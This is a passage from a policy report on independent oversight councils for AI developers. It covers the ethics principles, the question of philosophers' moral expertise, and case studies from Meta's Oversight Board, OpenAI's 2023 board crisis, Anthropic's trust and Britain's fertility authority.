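On 4 December 2026, King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where he had brought AI leaders together in September. About 60 people from the technology sector attended that meeting, according to 24 Chasa's *Крал Чарлз III приветства приемането на 10 принципа за по-добро регулиране*, a Bulgarian article that relays Agence France-Presse. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran confidential discussions that produced the ten principles. The King took no part in the discussions.

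The principles reported in Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design". Under them, humans would make the final decision to take a life, impose a sentence or refuse medical treatment. They also hold that technological power gives nobody a right to govern.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Anthropic helped develop the principles, so a supporter of a council could quote the line about power back to them. But the principles aren't binding, and according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), they aren't meant to prescribe a regulatory system or resolve every philosophical question. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said putting them into practice means being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. An external council could have a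 role in that accountability, though nobody at the launch proposed one.

*Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) that Pope Leo XIV issued in May 2026, applies the principles of Catholic social teaching to AI. One of these is subsidiarity, which holds that a higher authority shouldn't take over decisions that a smaller community can make well. An AI council that followed this principle might set outer limits on what models do and leave schools or families to decide the rest.

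*Pope Leo calls for vigilant approach to artificial intelligence* (Cakirtekin, 2026) reports that the Pope asked for independent oversight and warned that "a more moral AI is not enough" if only a few people determine its morality. The warning applies to a developer's staff and would apply equally to a small council of professors. According to *Magnifica Humanitas*, Spadaro's (2026) commentary on the Pope's letter, the Pope created a commission on AI from seven Vatican institutions the day after signing the letter. The commission has no authority over developers.

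Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI that technology companies couldn't be left to conduct the debate alone, and he asked religious communities, scholars, civil society and governments to help, according to The Nation Thailand's *Pope Leo XIV calls for AI to be 'disarmed' in first encyclical* (2026). The Week's *Vatican issues landmark AI Encyclical* (2026) adds that he agreed that external oversight is needed.

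Both the King and the Pope appeal to human dignity, and some ethicists distrust the term. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in *Dignity Is a Useless Concept* (2003) that it means nothing beyond respect for persons and their autonomy. Kass's council later published a volume of essays in reply, but the contributors didn't settle on one definition. An oversight council that cited dignity in a ruling would have to define the term, or a developer couldn't tell what the ruling required.

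### Philosophers who work for developers

AI developers already employ humanities scholars. Amanda Askell, a philosopher, leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character and wrote most of the model's 2026 constitution. At Google DeepMind, the political philosopher Iason Gabriel led a 2024 study of the ethics of AI assistants, including users' attachments to them. These scholars can influence a model before it is finished, which an outside council usually can't.

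Scholars of the humanities also bring their own philosophical positions. *Is there a philosopher in the house?* (Boles, 2026) covers a Harvard panel at which two industry employees disagreed about what a mind is. Jackson Kernion, who leads Anthropic's human feedback programme, said that the human mind isn't different in kind from a monkey's and that he had always liked the idea of the mind as a computer. Ken Archer of Microsoft thought human reason was distinct from other forms of intelligence. The public has no say in which of these views a company gets when it hires one of them.

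Council members differ from these scholars mainly in being independent. An employee can object to a decision but needs the employer's permission to publish the objection, and the employer can dismiss them.

### Are philosophers experts on morality?

A seat for a moral philosopher seems easiest to justify if philosophers know more about ethics than other people do. The British philosopher C. D. Broad wrote in 1952 that moral philosophers have no information about right and wrong that the public lacks. Peter Singer disagreed in *Moral Experts* (1972). He argued that someone who understands moral concepts, has practice in spotting bad arguments and can spend all day on a problem is more likely than most people to reach a sound conclusion.

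One difficulty for Singer is that moral judgements are hard to check. We can tell by evening whether a weather forecaster was right to predict rain, but as Sarah McGrath points out in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), we have no comparable independent way to measure someone's moral record. A council could confirm that a candidate had a doctorate in ethics, but not that the candidate's moral judgements were usually correct.

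Psychologists can at least test whether philosophers' judgements are stable. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, and Fiery Cushman, a psychologist, did this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave pairs of dilemmas to more than 300 philosophers and to larger groups of other academics and non-academics. In one dilemma of a typical pair, someone can save five people from a runaway rail vehicle by diverting it towards one person. In the other, they can save the five by pushing one person into its path. People who read the pushing case first tend to judge the diversion more harshly. The order makes no moral difference, yet it affected philosophers about as much as the other groups.

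Their second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), added a test of framing based on a well-known puzzle. A disease threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, while another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Each saves 200 on average. People usually prefer the certain option when they read that "200 will be saved" and the gamble when they read that "400 will die", though the two descriptions are equivalent. Philosophers showed this effect as strongly as other academics did. The effect was no smaller when they were made to pause and consider other ways of describing the case, or among those who reported expertise on the issue.

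*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, later tested ethicists and laypeople for five biases. Ethicists did slightly better than laypeople in some cases but still showed some of them. Together, the studies give little reason to prefer a philosopher's first reaction to anyone else's.

Defenders of philosophers' seats reply that a council needs people who are good at argument more than people with better intuitions. There is some evidence that studying philosophy teaches people to argue well. In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025), Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez used data on more than 600,000 American students and found that philosophy graduates did better than others on tests of verbal and logical reasoning, even after adjusting for philosophy students' higher scores on entering university.

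However, the 2012 experiment also showed why skill in argument may not be enough, since a clever person can use it to defend a bad first reaction. After the dilemmas, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked people which general moral principles they accepted, and the order of the cases had substantially changed the philosophers' answers. Some had apparently adopted a principle that fitted a verdict they had reached because of the order.

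A council can design its procedure to limit how much wording and order affect members' judgments. A developer might say that its model refuses 99 of every 100 dangerous requests or, equivalently, that it answers one. The council's staff should put both versions in the briefing. They could also give each member the cases in a different random order and have members write down their reasons before hearing each other's. Philosophers would then be useful mainly for questioning those reasons, and their own reasons would be questioned too.

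### One question, three kinds of scholar

Suppose a developer has to decide whether its model should encourage a lonely user to rely on it. Researchers can measure part of the problem. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week study of 981 people, found that heavier users tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Other experiments have found that companion chatbots relieve loneliness, at least for a while. A safety test could use such measures, but someone still has to decide what to count and how much dependence is too much.

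A historian could point out that lonely people relied on an artificial companion long before chatbots. In the early 1950s, American radio stations carried *The Lonesome Gal*, whose anonymous host spoke to each listener as if to a sweetheart. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl discussed the programme in a 1956 paper on one-sided relationships with performers. They thought such a relationship was harmless for most people but worrying when it replaced a social life. A historian would also ask who profited and what happened to listeners when a programme ended. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced an older model, GPT-4o, then restored it for paying customers after many users protested. Tests before a model's release wouldn't reveal the risk to users of later withdrawing it.

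A philosopher might ask what makes reliance bad, since some reliance helps people, as a crutch does while a leg heals. Anthropic's constitution uses a test that many philosophers would recognise, which is that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. An outside philosopher could point out a weakness in that test. People tend to lower their hopes to match what they can get, so a man who has talked mainly to a chatbot for two years may sincerely endorse the arrangement because he no longer expects a friend. The developer might then need to consider whether his other relationships are growing or shrinking, as well as what he says he wants.

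A theologian might ask what other people owe a lonely chatbot user. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document of January 2025, holds that AI can only simulate the relationships people are meant to have. In Judaism, visiting the sick is a duty, and arguably a person who sends a chatbot instead hasn't performed it. A safety test covers the user and the model, so it wouldn't detect that a care home had cut visiting hours because its residents now have a chatbot. Someone with no religion can share this concern, but if the argument depends on faith, a council would need another reason before imposing the conclusion on users who don't share that faith.

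These contributions could lead a council to require notice before a developer withdraws a companion model, forbid training a model to maximise the time lonely users spend with it, and ask for evidence on whether users have less contact with other people. A good psychologist might propose some of the same rules. The developer's own philosophers might too, but they would be asking their employer to give up revenue from the users who return most often.

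### Scholars don't resemble the public either

Critics can object that replacing engineers with professors swaps one unrepresentative group for another. In some respects, the professors are further from the public. Mitchell Langbert's *Homogeneous* (2018) found about 17 registered Democrats for every registered Republican in both philosophy and history among professors at leading American liberal arts colleges, and fewer than two in engineering. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about two-thirds of philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism, whereas roughly one American adult in 20 identifies as an atheist.

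The AEI council differs from the public in other ways. Seven of its 19 members work at Catholic universities or colleges, four of them at Notre Dame, and three work at AEI itself. The list includes no schoolteacher, trade unionist or novelist. The organisers could invite a different mix of scholars, but any council of professors would still leave out most of the population.

The best reply is that scholars would sit on a council for their skills, and other members would represent the public. A hospital board doesn't expect its surgeon to resemble the patients. This reply is convincing only if the lay members can outvote the scholars and the scholars appointed disagree with one another. Even then, scholars may dominate the discussion because they have more practice at arguing.

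A council could avoid much of this by giving scholars no vote. A panel chosen by lot would question a historian or a theologian in public, as it might an engineer, and then decide without these witnesses. But a witness who leaves after testifying can't object when the members misuse the testimony. Scholars could instead stay through the deliberations as non-voting advisers, with a right to publish their objections alongside the decision.

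## What happened when technology companies set up outside bodies?

Most of the councils described so far are only plans, but several technology companies have already asked outsiders to review their decisions. Some of those outsiders ended up in open conflict with the company. The cases are easiest to compare by the body's powers, who appointed and paid for it, the hardest test it faced, and the outcome.

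### Google closed its council after nine days

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council could advise Google but not make decisions. Google chose all eight members, and no trust or independent charter protected the council from the company.

The members of Google's council included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for James's removal, mainly because she opposed legal protections for transgender people. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April Google closed the council, which had never met.

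The case therefore gives no evidence about the quality of such a council's advice, but it shows that a company can create trouble for itself by choosing the members. James's critics saw her appointment as Google's endorsement of her views. Her defenders could answer that millions of Americans share those views, and that a council without any of them could hardly claim to represent the public. A random draw might well have seated someone who agreed with James, but employees couldn't have blamed Google for picking that person.

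### Axon's ethics board resigned over armed drones

Axon sells body cameras and Tasers to police forces. In 2018 it set up a board of outside experts in policing, civil liberties and computing to advise it on the ethics of AI. Axon chose the first members and paid for the board's work. The board couldn't stop a product, but it could publish its advice. In 2019 Axon followed its recommendation not to put facial recognition in body cameras.

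Axon consulted its ethics board about a small trial of Taser-carrying drones for police, and in 2022 most members opposed the idea. That May, a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive soon announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reports that Axon hadn't consulted the board about this plan and that nine of the 11 members resigned. Axon paused the project within days of announcing it.

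The resignations probably gave the members more influence over the drones than their vote had, but they could resign only once. Later that year Axon announced a replacement council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that recognise faces. The technology had improved since 2019, so Axon could reasonably argue that the original board's advice was out of date, but that board no longer existed to respond.

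### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta's Oversight Board has a much longer record. Mark Zuckerberg announced plans for it in 2018, when the company, then called Facebook, was in serious trouble. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of users, and United Nations investigators had linked hate speech on Facebook to violence against Rohingya Muslims in Myanmar. The Board began taking cases in 2020.

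Meta chose the first co-chairs of its Oversight Board and then picked the other founding members with them. The Board has since taken over most of the recruiting. It has 20 members from around the world, all experts in some aspect of social media regulation, so it looks more like a specialist court than a sample of the public. Meta pays for it through an irrevocable trust, which it started with $130 million.

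A case goes through these steps:

1. Meta removes a post or leaves it up. The person who posted it, or a person who reported it, asks Meta to reconsider.
2. If Meta doesn't change its mind, that person can appeal to the Board. Meta can also refer difficult cases itself.
3. The Board picks a few cases that raise wider questions and invites comments from the public.
4. A panel of members examines whether Meta followed its own rules, and then whether those rules respect international human rights law.
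5. The Board publishes a decision with reasons. If it says a post must come down or go back up, Meta must comply.
6. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta has 60 days to respond to these recommendations, and it may refuse them.

A ruling on a video by Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, shows the difference between an order and a recommendation. In a speech he streamed on Facebook, Hun Sen threatened his political opponents with beatings. Meta left the video up, and in 2023 the Board ordered its removal. In *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Kenji Yoshino, a law professor who sits on the Board, says members worried that Hun Sen would shut down the country's internet or expel Facebook. Meta still took the video down, but it declined the Board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months.

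The use of human rights law matters for the dispute over philosophers on councils. Yoshino thinks ethics alone is too subjective and too "insular" a basis for overseeing AI, whereas governments around the world have spent decades working out human rights law. Human rights law gives the Board a standard that Meta can't rewrite, but it covers speech in much more detail than it covers many of an AI developer's choices. It would help a council decide whether a model may refuse to discuss a political party, but offers little guidance on how fast a company should train the next model.

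The Board works slowly compared with the platforms it oversees. In September 2026 it ruled on two fake AI videos. One attributed invented remarks about refugees to a Scottish politician, and the other ridiculed a Muslim activist who had discussed menstrual health on television. According to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026), the Board ordered Meta to remove both and found Meta's rules fundamentally inadequate for the spread of AI-generated content. Meta said it would take down the video of the politician, but by then he had already described the strain it had caused him.

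### Has the Board improved Meta's decisions?

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) gives the figures that supporters usually cite. The Board has issued more than 200 decisions, or roughly 35 a year, and more than 300 recommendations. By its own count, Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations. Yoshino says Meta has obeyed every order on whether a post stays up.

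The adoption rate is easy to misread. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reports that Meta has implemented 75 percent of the Board's recommendations, without mentioning that the Board calculated the figure and included partial adoption. The rate also gives a small change in wording the same weight as a new policy. Meta could accept the easy recommendations and refuse the difficult ones, and the Board could avoid proposing things it expects Meta to refuse. Some of the changes might have happened without the Board.

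Still, *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, credits the Board with several specific improvements. The four writers are the Board's co-chairs, so they are well informed but not neutral. Meta now tells users which rule they broke when it removes a post, and it has a protocol for crises such as wars and contested elections. Since early 2025, users who commit a first minor violation can do a short educational exercise instead of getting a strike on their account. The Board also found that Meta was giving some prominent users special treatment, leaving their rule-breaking posts online for days during an extra review, and it made more than 32 recommendations about this.

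Yoshino believes the recommendations have had more effect than the binding orders. One order concerned a post that used a picture of a curtain and a pun to urge transgender people to kill themselves. The post plainly broke Meta's existing rules, so anyone at Meta who had looked at it properly would have removed it. The Board contributed more by asking whether Meta trained its moderators to recognise such coded messages. If Yoshino is correct, a council's right to publish advice and get an answer may matter as much as its power to decide cases. But companies may also take advice more seriously from a body that can sometimes give them orders.

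There is little independent evidence of the Board's effect. The closest to it in the discussion with Yoshino is the account of Kate Klonick, a law professor who watched from inside Meta as the company created the Board. She says many outside groups that were sceptical at first have come to value it, as have senior people at Meta who once tried to stop the project. She also says Meta's policy staff like the Board because it does difficult thinking for them. This could mean that the Board is useful, or that Meta doesn't find it very threatening.

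A better test would compare Meta's rate of mistakes before and after it adopted a recommendation. The Board has asked Meta to regularly publish data on how accurately it enforces its rules, which would let outside researchers try this comparison.

### The policy change Meta made without asking

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme and relax rules that had protected immigrants and LGBT people. He had reportedly consulted only a handful of people at the company. A co-chair of Meta's Oversight Board said the changes came as a surprise, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The Board's binding decisions cover particular posts and Meta keeps control of its policies, so the changes didn't break Meta's promise to follow those decisions.

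The Global Coalition for Tech Justice, which represents more than 250 civil society groups, fact-checkers and campaigners, called on the whole Board to resign. It argued that a board without real power was hiding Meta's disregard for human rights, and that a mass resignation would expose this. Some members of Congress also called the Board toothless.

The members stayed, and promised to use their rulings and recommendations to examine the changes. That April the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights, but Meta kept them in place.

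There are decent arguments both for resigning and for staying. At Axon, mass resignation coincided with a retreat by the company, and the public learned something from it that they might not have learned from another critical report. But resigning from Meta's Board would have ended the binding rulings for users who had no other appeal. Yoshino says the Board has only a keyhole view into Meta, which is still more than anyone else outside the company has. He also says he has seen no evidence that the Board shields Meta from regulation, and notes that it didn't slow the European Union's Digital Services Act. The Board didn't prevent that law from passing, but legislators there or elsewhere may still have asked less of Meta because the Board existed.

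Meta later considered abandoning the Board, according to Platformer reporting cited by Social Media Today. It decided instead to add $13 million, enough to keep the Board running through 2028. Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, confirms that the money will go into the irrevocable trust and says Meta has promised to keep referring cases and responding to recommendations. The new money is a tenth of Meta's original grant, but it adds to whatever the trust still holds. Even with the trust, the Board depends on Meta's willingness to provide more money every few years.

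### Why other companies didn't join

Meta hoped that other platforms would use the Board or copy it. Yoshino approached people he knew at other companies, but they all turned him down. He gives three reasons. Rivals saw the Board as controlled by Meta and worried about sharing confidential information with it. They also expected Meta to get the credit for any success. And because the Board publishes its reasoning, they could learn from its decisions without joining, which some told him they did.

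When a council publishes the reasons for its decisions, the public can check its work, but other companies have one less motive to join and pay for it. Yoshino thinks several companies should have funded the Board together from the start.

Klonick has a simpler explanation. After speaking to people at TikTok, YouTube and other platforms, she says they didn't set up boards mainly because their reputations weren't suffering as Meta's was. Yoshino fears that AI developers will also wait for a disaster. The Board has been seeking a role in AI since at least July 2026, when it said that leading models might be restricting free expression (Bell, 2026).

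### OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and lost

OpenAI put its oversight inside the company's own structure. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled the commercial business, and the nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. They could dismiss the chief executive, so they had more formal power than any other body in this section. The board chose its own new members, and its independent directors held no shares in the company. The business relied on money from investors, above all Microsoft.

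The directors didn't always know what the company was doing. Helen Toner, one of the independent directors, learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. She told SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI* that the board wasn't getting the information it needed to make sure the company did the right thing, and that it had concluded it could no longer trust Sam Altman.

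On 17 November 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, told Altman he was fired during a video meeting with the directors, according to Fortune (2023). The chairman, Greg Brockman, wasn't in the meeting and resigned from the company later that day. In public, the board said only that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it. Wired's *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* reports that Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI that week, wrote that the board hadn't removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

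More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft. Many of them also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been preparing a deal that would let them sell their shares. Altman returned after five days under a reorganised board, and Toner left.

People who were there still disagree about whether the dismissal was a mistake. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, helped bring Altman back. 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg event in June, quotes her as saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't. But her testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI supports the directors' complaint about candour. She said Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026).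 A law firm that investigated the episode for the new board concluded in 2024 that the old board had acted in good faith, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal.

Whoever was right, the directors' legal power to dismiss Altman was of little use once almost all the staff could leave for a company that could afford to hire them. The directors also explained so little that they made it harder for staff to support them. A detailed public explanation might have won over some employees, but perhaps not enough, given how much money was at stake.

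In a podcast interview in November 2026, Toner said she would "of course" vote the same way again and that the directors had known it would be painful. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that she wants different structures and more people with more perspectives involved, because the world would be in a bad position if its future depended on one trustworthy person. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) notes that she and another former director, Tasha McCauley, argued in 2024 that OpenAI's experiment in governing itself was insufficient without regulation. Their experience supports oversight with legal backing more than it supports another voluntary board.

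### OpenAI's later committees and councils

OpenAI has created several more bodies since the crisis. The most powerful is the Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors and can delay a model's release until the company deals with a risk. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. Fortune (2025) reports that in October 2025 California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new structure for raising money.

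The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in those agreements. The most important, in its view, is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. The 2023 board also had a duty to the mission, but the company's commitments to two states give public officials a reason to intervene if directors neglect that duty.

Kolter declined in 2025 to say whether the committee had ever stopped or delayed a model, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell a committee that has had no reason to object from one that is unwilling to. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable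 level. He also told readers to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

The committee soon received a public complaint, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired. In the early October letter, also addressed to two other OpenAI bodies, they said that their abrupt dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside safety organisations. The letter gives only their side of the dispute. But if employees are afraid to speak, the committee will miss problems that never appear in a formal report, just as the 2023 directors missed the launch of ChatGPT.

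Two other groups look more like the council this report is about, but have much less power. In 2025 OpenAI sought advice from a commission of people from outside the industry, including the labour organiser Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, who ran a health foundation. The membership was unusually broad for an AI developer, but The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem* points out that the commission's remit was OpenAI's philanthropy, not who controls its most advanced systems. That October the company set up a council of researchers in mental health and related fields. The members advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy use of AI, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), but OpenAI makes the decisions.

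In November 2026 OpenAI also let four outside assessors, including METR, examine its models and safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than Altman had promised. Under its terms with Apollo Research, one of the four, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports but can't demand a cut just because a finding is unfavourable.

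### Anthropic's trust appoints most of its directors

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees appoint company directors but don't inspect models or rule on releases themselves. They could choose one director at first and more over time, and Yoshino and Lemos report that their appointees now hold a majority of the board. That majority could in principle replace the chief executive or stop a release.

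Anthropic selected the first trustees, who had no financial stake in the company. Under the arrangement it described in 2023, trustees elect their successors. Paul Christiano, one of the original five, now sits on OpenAI's board. Apparently few people have both the expertise and the independence for these roles, so rival developers could end up with overseers who know each other well and think alike.

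Yoshino and Lemos call the trust innovative but list several weaknesses. Anthropic hasn't published the agreement that governs it, trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders have poorly understood powers to override the trust's decisions. Without the full agreement, outsiders can't tell how many shareholders an override would require or on what grounds they could act. Even if shareholders never used this power, trustees who know about it could hesitate to appoint a director whom investors would strongly oppose.

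Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar who proposed a council chosen by lot, finds the short terms odd for a body meant to think long term. A trustee who must be renewed every year may avoid unpopular decisions. If the trustees do elect their successors, though, that trustee would depend on fellow trustees for renewal, not on Anthropic's managers. The published terms are a reason for concern, but they don't prove that the company controls the trust.

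Anthropic's trust hasn't faced a public test like the one OpenAI's board faced in 2023. Klonick asks why it would do any better than an ordinary board if a director or trustee opposed a popular chief executive. Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave too, and its investors might support them. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance its mission against profit. That duty would give directors some protection in court, but it wouldn't stop employees from walking out.

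### What the cases have in common

| Body | Powers | Who appointed and paid | Hardest known test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Advice | Google | Staff protest over a member | Google closed it after nine days |
| Axon's ethics board | Advice | Axon | Taser drones for schools | Nine of 11 members resigned, and Axon paused the plan |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Orders on posts, advice on policy | Meta chose the first co-chairs and funds a trust | Policy changes of January 2025 | Members stayed and the changes stood |
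| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Dismissing the chief executive | Directors chose new directors; investors funded the business | Removal of Sam Altman | Altman returned after five days |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Delaying releases | Members come from OpenAI's own board | Complaint from dismissed staff | No public ruling |
| Anthropic's trust | Appointing most directors | Anthropic chose the first trustees, who elect successors | None in public | None yet |

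Outsiders had the most success with decisions that mattered little to the company. Meta can restore or remove a single post with little consequence, apart from rare cases such as Hun Sen's. Companies tended to make larger decisions without first consulting their overseers, as when Axon announced its school drones, Meta changed its moderation rules and OpenAI launched ChatGPT. These overseers had very different formal powers, but all found out too late to use them.

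Employees also had surprising influence. Google's staff helped end a council before it met, and OpenAI's staff reversed a decision that the directors had the legal right to make. Anyone designing a council for an AI developer should probably consider how the company's engineers will react to its first unpopular ruling, because engineers are hard to replace.

None of the six bodies reserved seats for the general public, and the companies or existing members chose who joined. Nobody has tested a body with randomly chosen members and real power over a technology company, so these cases can't show whether the public would defend such a council more strongly than it defended Meta's.

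### What so few cases can't show

Companies created all of these bodies voluntarily and decided how much power to give them. Meta may therefore have complied with its Board's orders only because it had been careful to promise no more than it could accept. It might not comply as readily if the Board could reject a new product. The failures at Google and Axon are also weak evidence about how a council would fare if a statute protected it from closure.

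The bodies also differ in too many ways for anyone to identify what made one last longer than another. The Oversight Board has survived for six years with funding protected by a trust, published reasons for its decisions, a narrow remit and an unusually rich parent company. Any of these could explain its survival. Supporters tend to credit the trust, but Meta might have tolerated the Board just as long without one, because the Board rarely interferes with anything that earns Meta much money.

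Public conflicts are also much easier to find than quiet influence. An executive might drop a risky plan because a committee would object, and nobody outside the company would hear of it. A committee might also approve everything for years without attracting attention, and the public record would look the same. On the most important decision in AI, whether to release a frontier model, none of these bodies is publicly known to have stopped a developer that wanted to go ahead.

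## How have councils with lay members worked in other fields?

Technology companies' outside bodies provide little evidence about lay members, because none of the companies reserved seats for the public. Medicine, biology and broadcasting have longer experience with them. Some bodies in these fields can refuse a licence or stop an experiment. Researchers have studied others, recording what their lay members said and how they voted.

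### How a philosopher's committee led to Britain's fertility authority

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. Four years later the British government asked Mary Warnock, a moral philosopher and former headmistress, to chair a committee on how the law should treat the new techniques. Its 16 members included doctors, an embryologist, lawyers, social workers and a theologian.

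In 1984 the committee recommended that scientists be allowed to study human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, and that an independent authority license both the research and the clinics. It wanted the authority to have substantial lay membership and a lay chair, because the public wouldn't trust a body that seemed to serve particular interest groups.

The 14-day limit had some basis in biology, because at about that point the first trace of a body axis appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. But the members never agreed on what an embryo is owed. Three of the 16 opposed all research on embryos, and seven opposed creating embryos for research. The committee published these dissents with its recommendations. In 1985 the House of Commons gave initial approval, by 238 votes to 66, to a bill that would have banned all embryo research, but it ran out of time. Parliament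 adopted the limit and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) in 1990, after six years of argument. Warnock's committee therefore had much more effect on the law than the President's Council on Bioethics, but elected politicians made the final decision.

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* requires at least a third but fewer than half of the authority's members, not counting the chair and deputy chair, to come from medicine, embryology or the funding of embryo research. Doctors can't be chair or deputy chair. An authority of 14 would therefore have four or five professionals and nine or ten lay members. According to the UK government's *Member of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority information pack for applicants*, anyone who would count as a professional can't apply for a lay post. Parliament later used a similar rule for the body that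 oversees the use of human tissue. Under *The human tissue authority*, a schedule to the law that created that body, at least half the members must never have had a professional interest in the work.

In the UK, creating or storing a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) is a crime. The HFEA can inspect a clinic, attach conditions to its licence, or suspend or revoke it, so it has all but the weakest powers that a council for AI developers might have. The HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) divide the licensing work between a Licence Committee and an Executive Licensing Panel. The panel consists of staff, so the HFEA's members don't have to meet for every routine renewal.

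The design's weak point is how its members are appointed. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* lets the Secretary of State, a government minister, appoint every member of the authority, including the chair. The quota for lay members prevents the minister from filling the authority with fertility doctors, but the minister can still choose laypeople who share the government's opinions.

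### From consultation to birth: the mitochondrial decision

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in those genes can kill a child. By 2012 researchers in Newcastle were developing a way to move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. A girl born this way could pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children. Opponents worried about the technique's safety and feared that allowing this genetic change would make it easier to allow others.

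The government asked the HFEA, then chaired by the historian Lisa Jardine, to find out what the public thought. The HFEA held workshops and public meetings, surveyed a representative sample of about 1,000 people, and put a questionnaire online that was open to anyone.

Most people in the survey and the workshops were favourable, but most of those who chose to fill in the questionnaire were opposed. In March 2013 the HFEA advised ministers that there was general support, provided there was strict regulation. Critics objected that it had discounted the larger set of responses. The authority had a sound reason, because campaigners can mobilise people to answer an open questionnaire but not to join a random sample. But an authority that wanted to refuse could have cited the questionnaire just as easily.

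Panels of scientists reviewed the safety evidence separately. The House of Commons approved the technique by 382 votes to 128 in February 2015, and the Lords agreed. The HFEA waited for one more scientific review before it allowed clinics to apply, in December 2016. It licensed the Newcastle clinic the following March. An HFEA committee still has to approve each patient. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported the births of eight babies.

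Scientists judged the risks, Parliament decided whether to permit the technique, and the authority decided who could use it and for whom. This division of labour kept a dispute about values from becoming a dispute about data. The lay members' contribution is harder to identify because they decided jointly with the professionals, and there is no similar authority without lay members to compare with.

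### Cambridge residents review recombinant DNA

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms. Some biologists feared that a dangerous new microbe might escape. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two crowded meetings and then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments requiring the two highest of four containment levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also set up the Experimentation Review Board, whose nine members included several people who worked in public health but no research scientists.

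The members, who included a nun and a nurse, heard from biologists on both sides over several months. In January 1977 they recommended allowing research at the second-highest level of containment, provided that laboratories followed some extra rules as well as the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. The Harvard Crimson noted that the board took many of the extra rules from other groups that had studied the subject.

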